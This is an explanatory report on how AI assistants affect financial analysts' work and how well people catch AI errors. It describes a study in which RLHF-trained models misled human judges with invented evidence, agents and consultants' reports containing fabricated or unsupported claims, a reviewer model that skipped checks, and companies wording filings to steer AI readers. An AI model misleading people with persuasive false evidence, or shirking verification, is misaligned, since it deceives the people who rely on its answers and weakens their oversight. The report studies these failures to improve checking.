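In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found a similar pattern at investment banks and examined what analysts did with the freed time. Banks' AI investments were associated with faster forecasts after companies filed their annual reports, especially once US rules required companies to tag the numbers in machine-readable form. Analysts at these banks also participated more in earnings calls, covered new companies and industries, and made better and bolder forecasts. The forecasts improved most where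 private information mattered and analysts could get it. This suggests that the software handled more of the public documents while analysts spent more time gathering information that was not in them.

Both studies have a selection problem, because a brokerage that can afford a large AI programme can probably also afford better analysts, data and training. Much of the AI may also not have been generative. According to the first version of Xue and colleagues' paper, an earlier draft of Shanthikumar and Yoo's paper measured AI investment by hiring between 2010 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. But Shanthikumar and Yoo also examined Morgan Stanley's launch of AskResearchGPT, an in-house generative assistant for research, and found results that agreed with their main findings.

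In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT for about a month, so analysts there did not choose whether to have it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found wider gaps between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares, a sign that the market had become less well informed. These results are stronger evidence that ChatGPT helped analysts produce forecasts than that it made each forecast more accurate.

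Sheng and colleagues, cited by Xue and colleagues, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned higher abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what their exposure to the market would explain. Extra information might benefit a fund even if it doesn't improve an analyst's forecasts. When the evidence on a company conflicts, the fund can choose not to trade the shares, but the analyst still has to publish a forecast.

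### Can workload or the type of tool explain the difference?

Xue and colleagues propose that ChatGPT freed Italian analysts' attention by taking over routine tasks, while FactSet's assistant used up attention by supplying extra material. If so, the harm to forecasts would appear mainly among busy analysts.

Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduced the effects of fatigue, so it should help most when an analyst makes many forecasts. Xue and colleagues based their busy-day test on the same idea but found that accuracy fell most on those days. If both results are right, workload alone can't explain why they conflict, and the tools or the way analysts used them must differ.

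The type of tool is a more plausible explanation. Software that extracts numbers from a filing shortens a job the analyst had to do anyway, as in the Federal Reserve experiment on bank reports. A tool that suggests ten more charts and three more industry trends gives the analyst more to read. But the two types overlap, because Mercury also automates charts and data searches, and Morgan Stanley's assistant retrieves information too. None of these studies gave comparable analysts different tools, so the explanation remains untested.

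The effect may also depend on how much analysts rely on AI. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a preprint, found that moderate use improved forecasts but excessive reliance reduced the benefit. This could explain why a brokerage's average improves while some of its analysts do worse. It would explain the FactSet result only if those analysts relied heavily on the assistant, which cannot be determined from a citation.

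The safest conclusion for employers is that AI can improve forecasts if it removes work and leaves analysts time to think. The FactSet study is a reason to monitor forecast accuracy after introducing a research tool, especially in small teams, but it is weak evidence that such tools generally make forecasts worse.

### When an agent writes the whole report

Analysts rarely delegate the forecast itself to AI. The analysts Christ and colleagues interviewed used AI to learn about unfamiliar industries, collect figures from filings and earnings calls, and edit their drafts. Fewer than 3% of survey respondents said AI's main use was producing independent forecasts.

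Christ and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 correctly predicted changes in companies' earnings 60% of the time, compared with 53% for the analysts' consensus. Cao, Jiang and colleagues, in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, found that their purpose-built AI analyst had the greatest advantage with complex companies and large volumes of open information. People remained competitive when a forecast depended on institutional knowledge, such as the value of a company's intangible assets, and combining the two had the most potential. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, studied GPT's forecasts after companies announced their results. The model focused on much the same parts of the narrative as people did, but this did not always make it more accurate, and its skill with numbers varied greatly between contexts.

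Complete reports are a harder test. Professional analysts outscored every agent in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), the comparison that AllMind cites. The JPMorgan researchers collected 100 professional reports on 25 large US companies from two research firms, then had four commercial agents write reports on the same companies and quarters in the same format. GPT-5 graded the writing, after its judgments matched those of human experts on 80% of comparisons in a small trial.

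The professionals' lead over the agents was largest in coherence and in explaining causes. The agents were about as good as the professionals at stating and justifying their assumptions, but everyone scored around two out of four or less on this.

Haque and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the companies' later results. For each forecast F and actual figure A, the error is

|A − F| / ((|A| + |F|) / 2)

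so a forecast of 110 for an actual figure of 100 has an error of about 9.5%. The table compares one of the research firms with Grok, the agent with the lowest overall error.

| Forecast | Professional analysts' error | Grok's error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| Operating profit | 5.3% | 19.3% |
| Net profit | 7.4% | 14.3% |
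| Earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| Free cash flow | 51.9% | 12.6% |
| Overall, as published | 17.1% | 17.5% |

AllMind notes that one agent, Grok, came close to the professionals overall, but this depends on the free cash flow row. Without that row, the simple average error is 11.5% for the professionals and 18.1% for Grok. The figures for earnings per share are also puzzling. Earnings per share is essentially net profit divided by the number of shares, yet the professionals' error was nearly four times as large on one as on the other, so the rows may use different definitions or different sets of companies.

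The agents did better at picking shares. After six months, 77% of the buy and sell recommendations from OpenAI's agent had pointed in the right direction, compared with 53% for the professionals. But the agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. The researchers told the agents to ignore later information, and they cited very little of it, but an agent could still have seen a later article in its search results. The same advantage would have helped the agents' profit forecasts, so their larger errors there are stronger evidence of a weakness.

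These agents ran on models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. On BigFinanceBench, the test of analysts' derivations, the best score rose from 58.8% in the original paper to 67.1% by August 2026.

The quality of the writing was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini's agent wrote the highest-rated AI reports, but 17% of its claims did not appear in the source it cited, compared with 11% for OpenAI's. At an average of 27 claims per report, that is nearly five unsupported claims in each, which an analyst would have to find before publishing.

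## Can a non-expert tell when an answer is wrong?

In experiments, people without specialist training accept many wrong AI answers, especially when they have too little time to read the source. Experts also miss many errors. Expertise depends on the subject, so an excellent lawyer can be a non-expert at reading a balance sheet.

### A debt figure that seems to check out

Suppose a pension fund lends only to companies whose debt is less than 2.5 times their annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. One of its trustees, a retired engineer, gives an assistant the annual report of the pump maker from the earlier example and asks whether the company qualifies. The assistant answers that debt is $2.0 billion and profit is $1.0 billion, so the ratio is 2.0. It cites a page for each figure, and the trustee finds both figures there and approves the loan.

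Sixty pages later, a footnote describes a supplier finance programme. A bank pays the company's suppliers early, and the company owes the bank $900 million, which it lists with its ordinary unpaid bills instead of its debt. Many credit analysts would add this amount:

(2.0 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 2.9

The company is then over the fund's limit. An analyst might suspect this before reading the footnote, because the unpaid bills grew 40% in a year when sales grew 5%. The analyst also knows that such programmes exist and where companies disclose them. The trustee checked everything in the answer and had no reason to look for something it left out.

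### Why the usual signs of quality mislead

People who can't judge the content of work often judge it by its style. Clear writing, a confident tone and plenty of references suggest that a person has taken care. Language models produce all of these whether or not the content is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call this "expert mimicry" and point out that models present invented facts in the same fluent language as true ones.

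Specialists may still pick up clues from style. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache specialists tried to tell a colleague's summary from those of three language models. They succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with about 25% expected from guessing. But recognising who wrote a summary is a different skill from finding its mistakes.

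Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These reviewers were AI systems, but people face the same difficulty, because a reader notices missing information only if they expected to see it.

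Citations help less than they seem to, since a model may cite a real clause that doesn't govern the question. Legal research tools that retrieve real sources also produce false statements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that reports rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are for tools that predate the current models.

Some answers have no single passage that could confirm them. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) gives the example of asking an AI research platform whether Tesla has reported any material change to its accounting policies in the last few years. The platform can cite a change if there was one, but the user can confirm that there was none only by reading several years of filings, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The same is true of a claim that a company's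 main risks are unchanged, or that its contracts contain no unusual terms.

### Three minutes with a long text

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers about texts they don't have time to finish. The 35 participants were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each person saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice between them with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes at Anthropic's estimate of average reading speed. They earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if they were not.

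The researchers compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. A second model stood in for the human raters during training. The researchers ran the experiment with two versions of this stand-in:

| What the stand-in rater learned from | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before and after |
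|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments about similar questions | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |

Someone guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. People did only slightly better than guessing before the training, and with the first stand-in they did worse than guessing after it. The model had become hardly any more accurate. People used the full three minutes both times, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. One person accepted a wrong answer because made-up statistics seemed to support it.

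*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later found serious faults in the training. The model had seen only the beginning of each story, and in 86% to 88% of the examples this was too little to work out the right answer. The stand-in rater had not seen the story at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the second stand-in and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

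They did not repeat the part with human judges. The original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its results with human judges are still useful because they show how readily hurried readers accept a persuasive wrong answer, even with the source in front of them.

### Showing people the model's second choice

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that included some of the same kind of long passages, collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. More than 420 members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. After the researchers set aside one group of questions that was too easy for the model, it got 68.9% of the test questions right, while a majority vote of the people who answered each question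 got 49.9%. On the long passages, the model scored 80.6% and the majority vote 61.1%.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The model was wrong on about 31%, so people working alone would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors, even if they had known which questions to check.

Nobody has such a list in practice. The researchers tried using the model's confidence to decide when to take the human answer, but its confidence was often about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. The best combination of people and model reached 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the model alone.

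The researchers also tested whether people would do better if they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They chose questions on which the model was least confident. On 122 test questions, the average person's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from the 46 questions the model had got right, on which people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The study had too few questions to rule out a modest benefit on this second group. But people tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

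The suggestions were most useful when they saved work, for example by giving people one specific thing to look for in a long text. On the long passages in this part of the study, people's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, still below the model's 62.5%, but only 16 questions used these passages. On tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, and an employee with a 300-page report has a strong incentive to do the same.

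### Assistants with an employer's name on them

Many people use these systems through a company's chatbot or an employer's in-house tool. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on how people respond to wrong answers from such advisers. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can do any one of these without the others. The pension trustee verified the debt figure, failed to find the error and relied on the answer.

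Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of advisers backed by an organisation, so most of their evidence comes from related settings, such as AI search and medical advice. Of the 18 studies they list, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When people in these studies accepted a wrong answer, it is usually unclear whether they never doubted it or checked it badly. An employer would need to know which, because training staff to be suspicious won't help those who already are but don't know where to look.

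Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In one experiment on choosing a car, people preferred searching with a language model to ordinary search, even when the model led them to less accurate decisions. In a different experiment, explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

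People can get poor results even with a good model. In a study of medical advice, members of the public who used leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the same models did alone. They did no better than people who used their usual sources. Whether staff check a tool's answers less when it carries their employer's brand remains an open question.

### Does expertise solve the problem?

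Experts have the background knowledge that the trustee lacked, but they don't always use it. In the experiment described earlier, trained consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a task beyond the model's abilities.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts notice errors in AI output, though in teaching rather than finance. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then reviewed the videos again alongside an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of these scores with ones at least two points away, which left 26 planted errors that a viewer could identify from the video. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

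The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted incorrect scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They were better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Suppose a reviewer did equally well on the equity team's 240 yearly updates, 12 of which contain an error. The reviewer would catch about five errors and miss seven. They would also object to about 23 of the 228 correct updates, so more than four out of five objections would be mistaken.

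The experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 17% of them after seeing a correct AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. In this experiment, though, leaving a rating alone was often the right response, because the experts had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. Of the ratings they did revise after a planted error, 17% moved in the wrong direction, so the errors misled them in only about

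0.21 × 0.17 ≈ 4%

of cases. An analyst who receives a finished draft usually has no earlier answer of their own to fall back on.

An expert's knowledge can also be too narrow for the document. One of the biology videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts rated the explanation as essentially correct when working without AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. Readers of a long annual report face the same problem, since it covers tax, pensions, lawsuits and accounting, and few analysts know all of these well.

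Expert review in academic publishing misses many fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to nonexistent works. Preprint moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them. Anyone can look up a reference in about a minute, which suggests that most of these were never checked.

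Reviewers also overlook errors that take more skill to find. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checking tool on 60 randomly selected published papers about AI. They confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, more than four per paper, and judged 86 of them relatively serious. The true number is probably higher, because in a separate test the tool found only 60% of the mistakes the researchers had inserted. Many of the mistakes in the published papers were presumably ordinary human errors. But if reviewers miss several mistakes in a paper that a colleague took months to write, a quick look at an assistant's draft is unlikely to catch everything.

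### Errors that reached clients and courts

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report on its automated system of welfare penalties, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth 440,000 Australian dollars. According to the Associated Press, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media.

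Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, the firm removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. Anyone who looked for the fake book in a library catalogue would have found that it didn't exist, but Rudge had a reason to be suspicious because he knew the professor's work.

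KPMG had a similar embarrassment in June 2026. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes invented material in the firm's own report about AI. It also relays a warning from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, that false citations are becoming more common. KPMG is not a bank, so this case is only indirectly from finance. Consultants publish their reports and courts publish their decisions, but failures inside banks are less likely to become public because a bank that finds a wrong figure in an internal model has little reason to announce it.

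Courts provide the best count of AI errors that users miss, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. In the first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, which the airline's lawyers had been unable to find. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide about such material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so the people responsible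 are often non-experts with no lawyer to check their work.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models, and told Robert that he does not consider the total very high.

Some of the decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The four figures for 2026 total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so Charlotin appears to have added many older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters may also grow.

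Charlotin's database can include only errors that somebody caught, and invented cases are the easiest to catch because a search for them finds nothing. Someone has to read the decision to discover that a filing misdescribes a real case. The database also records these misdescriptions when courts identify them. Its entry for a UK immigration case from November 2025 lists one invented decision and four real ones that the lawyer had misrepresented.

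A dispute over legal fees in Delaware shows how such an error can survive even after someone points it out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court in January that the other side's filing contained made-up quotations and false statements of the law. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using an AI tool to revise the filing and not checking the citations. The lawyer also submitted a correction, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

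The cited cases were real, so looking up their names would have revealed nothing wrong. The lawyer was also familiar with AI. According to Brinsa, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

In the Deloitte, *Mata* and *Leiske* cases, outsiders with specialist knowledge and a reason to look closely noticed the problems. Lawyers have such a reader in every dispute because the other side gains by finding mistakes, but most of an analyst's internal work has no opposing side to check it.

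### Filings worded for AI readers

Companies know that investors now use AI to read their filings. According to Bloomberg Government, some have begun to draft filings in ways that make AI models more likely to miss or play down facts that executives would rather not highlight. The article doesn't name these companies or estimate how many there are.

Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, runs a class exercise in which students try to get a more favourable response from an AI model by rearranging a company's annual report. They can move paragraphs and whole sections but can't rewrite the text. This can work because some models are less likely to use material in the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the effect. The exercise shows that the technique is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often companies use it.

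AI can also make information hidden this way easier to find. Wesley Gray, chief executive of the asset manager Alpha Architect, told Bloomberg Government that companies could once bury information deep in a document, "but now everyone has a supercomputer". An analyst who asks specifically about supplier finance may turn up a footnote that would once have taken an afternoon to find. The pension trustee, who asked only whether the company qualified, would be much easier to mislead.

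## What makes checking more reliable, and how much of the time saved does it use up?

People check an AI answer faster, and about as accurately, when they can see the relevant source passages beside it. When they see another AI's explanation instead, they are faster still but miss most of the errors. In OpenAI's tests of professional work, experts took 27% as long to review a piece of work as to produce one. Most of the time saved therefore remains after checking if the drafts are usually good, but very little remains if reviewers have to redo many of them.

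### The full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared these aids directly. They recruited 162 members of the US public online and gave each person 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers included where a study took place and what the researchers recommended. About 30% were wrong, and participants had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

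The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each aid. Some could open and search the whole article, some saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and some saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
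| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are a derivation from the published averages. Let d be the share of wrong answers that people caught and f the share of correct answers that they rejected. Then

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × d

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × (1 − d)

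Subtracting one from the other gives

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the full article, that is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 74%. The results are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers is an average.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have been right 70% of the time. People who saw explanations caught only two in five wrong answers, yet they were as confident in their judgments as everyone else. They also rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who had the full article.

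People who saw passages caught the most errors, partly because they rejected more of both the correct and incorrect answers. At work, someone has to spend time rechecking each correct answer that is rejected.

For short facts, such as a location, the choice of aid made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

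The task in the experiment was easier than checking a financial report. The articles were written for the general public, and participants did not have to search 300 pages for a footnote. The researchers also had to plant the errors, because the model's original answers were all correct. They had the model write plausible wrong answers, for example by replacing Scotland with Canada. The study did not test professionals, who might be more careful and would know the material better.

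The explanations were at an unusual disadvantage because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes objected anyway. A model that tried to find mistakes would probably mislead people less.

Passages can also miss relevant information that the answer left out, because the software looked for paragraphs that resembled the answer. This experiment could not show that weakness. For the pension trustee who asked about the pump maker's debt, the software would probably have returned the pages with the correct debt and profit figures, but not the footnote on supplier finance.

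### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when people checked individual sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They then showed different parts of its output to different groups of about 72 people each.

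The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and gave the right verdict about 60% of the time. When the verdict was right, seeing only the search results and quotations helped people, who judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance.

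Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than without help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Several warnings that the assistant could be mistaken did not prevent the loss of accuracy when it was wrong.

The benefit of showing evidence disappeared with practice. By a later round, people from the same pool had improved their unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate. An aid that helps new staff may therefore make them less accurate a few months later.

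Evidence can help people only if they look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim.

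Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. But the explanations made no detectable difference to how often people followed the AI's advice. Overall, participants followed it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

This seems to conflict with the CSIRO result, where explanations greatly increased acceptance. One likely reason is that CSIRO's participants had the explanation instead of the source, while Warren and colleagues' participants had both. Participants in the fact-checking study who didn't accept the AI's verdict could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. An analyst with a deadline would have to do it, and might follow wrong advice more often.

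### When a check pays for itself

An assistant saves time overall only if the hours it frees exceed the time spent on asking, checking and repairs, plus the cost of errors that get through:

net gain = T − t − c − p·d·r − p·(1 − d)·L

Here T is the time the job takes by hand, t the time to ask the assistant, and c the time to check its answer. The error rate is p, and d is the share of errors the check catches. The time to repair an error is r, and L is the harm from an error the check misses, expressed as time.

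In a hypothetical case, an analyst needs a summary of an industry report for colleagues. Writing it by hand would take 60 minutes, and asking the assistant takes 5. One in ten of the assistant's drafts contains an error that matters. An error takes 5 minutes to repair if someone catches it, and wastes 30 minutes of a colleague's time if nobody does.

Now suppose the analyst needs a figure for a client document. The other numbers stay the same, but an error that gets past the check takes 20 hours to deal with, because the bank has to trace it, reissue the document and explain the mistake to the client.

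These inputs and the 20 minutes allowed for checking against the full document are illustrative. The catch rates and the relative speeds of the other checks come from the CSIRO experiment. All figures in the table are in minutes.

| Method of checking | Time to check | Net gain, internal summary | Net gain, client figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52 | −65 |
| AI explanation | 11 | 42 | −28 |
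| Full document | 20 | 34 | 3 |
| Three passages | 14 | 40 | 17 |

The analyst does best not to check the summary, because unchecked errors take up an average of only 3 minutes per summary. Skipping the check on the client figure saves 55 minutes on the day but adds an average of 120 minutes of work later. Relying on an explanation is quicker than reading the source, but it lets through so many errors that the bank would do better without the assistant.

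Checking the client figure against the full document uses up 20 of the 55 minutes saved, or 36%. The errors that still get through use up another 31 minutes on average, more than the check itself.

A check is worth doing when

p·d·(L − r) > c

With passages and an error rate of 10%, checking is worthwhile only if an error would lose the bank more than about three hours. If a better model made errors in only 1% of drafts, the threshold would rise to about 30 hours, and checking this client figure would no longer be worthwhile. But the bank would need good evidence that the error rate was 1%.

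The formula assumes that work done by hand has no errors. This is too generous to people, since analysts' manual answers in the Federal Reserve experiment on bank reports matched the earlier team's only 53% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) avoids the problem by counting only the extra errors that come with the assistant. If 2% of figures produced by hand would also have reached the client with an error, every result in the client column improves by 24 minutes, though the explanation would still lose 4 minutes.

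Lijo also calculates how expensive an error can be before a tool stops paying. In the experiment with consultants on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, those who had the model and some training in using it finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 without it. Their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher:

(37.7 − 26.2) / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

So the model was worth using only if a wrong answer cost less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Bad advice to a client would usually cost far more. But the consultant may not bear that cost, which gives busy staff a reason to skip checks that their employer would want.

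For whole documents, the best figures on checking time come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) paper. As Lijo reports, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work. Even if a model produced perfect drafts instantly, an expert who reviewed every one could work at most

404 / 109 ≈ 3.7

times as fast. With GPT-5, graders preferred the model's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redid all the other tasks from scratch, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast, and reviewing and redoing drafts would use up nearly all of the time saved. Current models are better and experts can often repair a draft instead of starting again, so the true gain is probably well above that. It can't exceed 3.7, though, unless the reviews themselves become faster.

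### Links, samples and second opinions

Firms can present answers in ways that make them easier to check. Irons and colleagues note that Google and Perplexity link to full sources, while Elicit, a research tool, shows matching passages. The experiments support putting the passage next to the answer, because many people never click on a link. A list of questions that an expert would ask, such as whether the company uses supplier finance, might cover some of what the passages leave out, but none of these experiments tested that.

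In their public statements, banks mostly describe who reviews the work. They don't say how many errors these reviews catch, and the formula can't be used without that number.

Checking a sample takes less time than checking everything, but it mainly measures the error rate. If the equity team checks a random 24 of its 240 updates a year, the sample will include on average about one of the 12 that contain an error, and more than a quarter of the time it will include none. A clean sample of 24 rules out only error rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 clean checks in a row, which is more than a year of updates, and a new version of the model could make the old checks irrelevant.

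A second human reviewer would catch many more errors if the two people's mistakes were unrelated. With the 74% catch rate from the CSIRO experiment, only

0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 7%

of errors would get past both. In practice, people tend to miss the same things. Individuals in Jain and colleagues' first round were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people raised this to 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Two analysts with the same training may well overlook the same footnote.

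Jain and colleagues got a better result by dividing the work between people and the model. Their fact-checking model alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the sentences on which the model was least confident, and to 91.3% when they also saw its evidence. This worked because the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, unlike in Xu and colleagues' study. They measured confidence by running the model 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict, which requires more computing.

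Another model is the cheapest source of a second opinion. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The model could look up lines in the financial statements one at a time, and it caught 32% of the errors when limited to one line, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

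The reviewing model's instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the model this, it checked thoroughly and no errors got through. When he told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

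Sometimes the draft has no errors for the second model to find. When no errors were planted, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that drafted the briefs, made no mistakes in 140 of them. In a separate comparison, having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, with no gain in accuracy. These were simple extraction tasks, and models make far more errors when they have to choose definitions or build forecasts.

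The experiment involved one reviewer model and one kind of brief, but it suggests that a firm should require a second model to look up every important figure instead of letting it decide how much to check. Like a person working from passages, a model that checks the nine figures in a brief will not notice that a tenth is missing.

### What regulators and professions require

In the United States, most of the binding rules on checking predate AI assistants. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of the brokerage regulator's annual oversight report, explains that FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as to any other tool. One of these, Rule 3110, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA also found that its member firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them.

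In a 2025 report, FINRA suggests that firms test generative AI tools before using them, keep logs of prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used, and have people review outputs and check regularly for errors. For AI agents, it suggests that firms decide where a person must step in and track what the agent does. The report was released on 9 December 2025 (Covington, *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*, 2025). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the report creates no new legal obligations but expects FINRA's examiners to focus on these areas in 2026.

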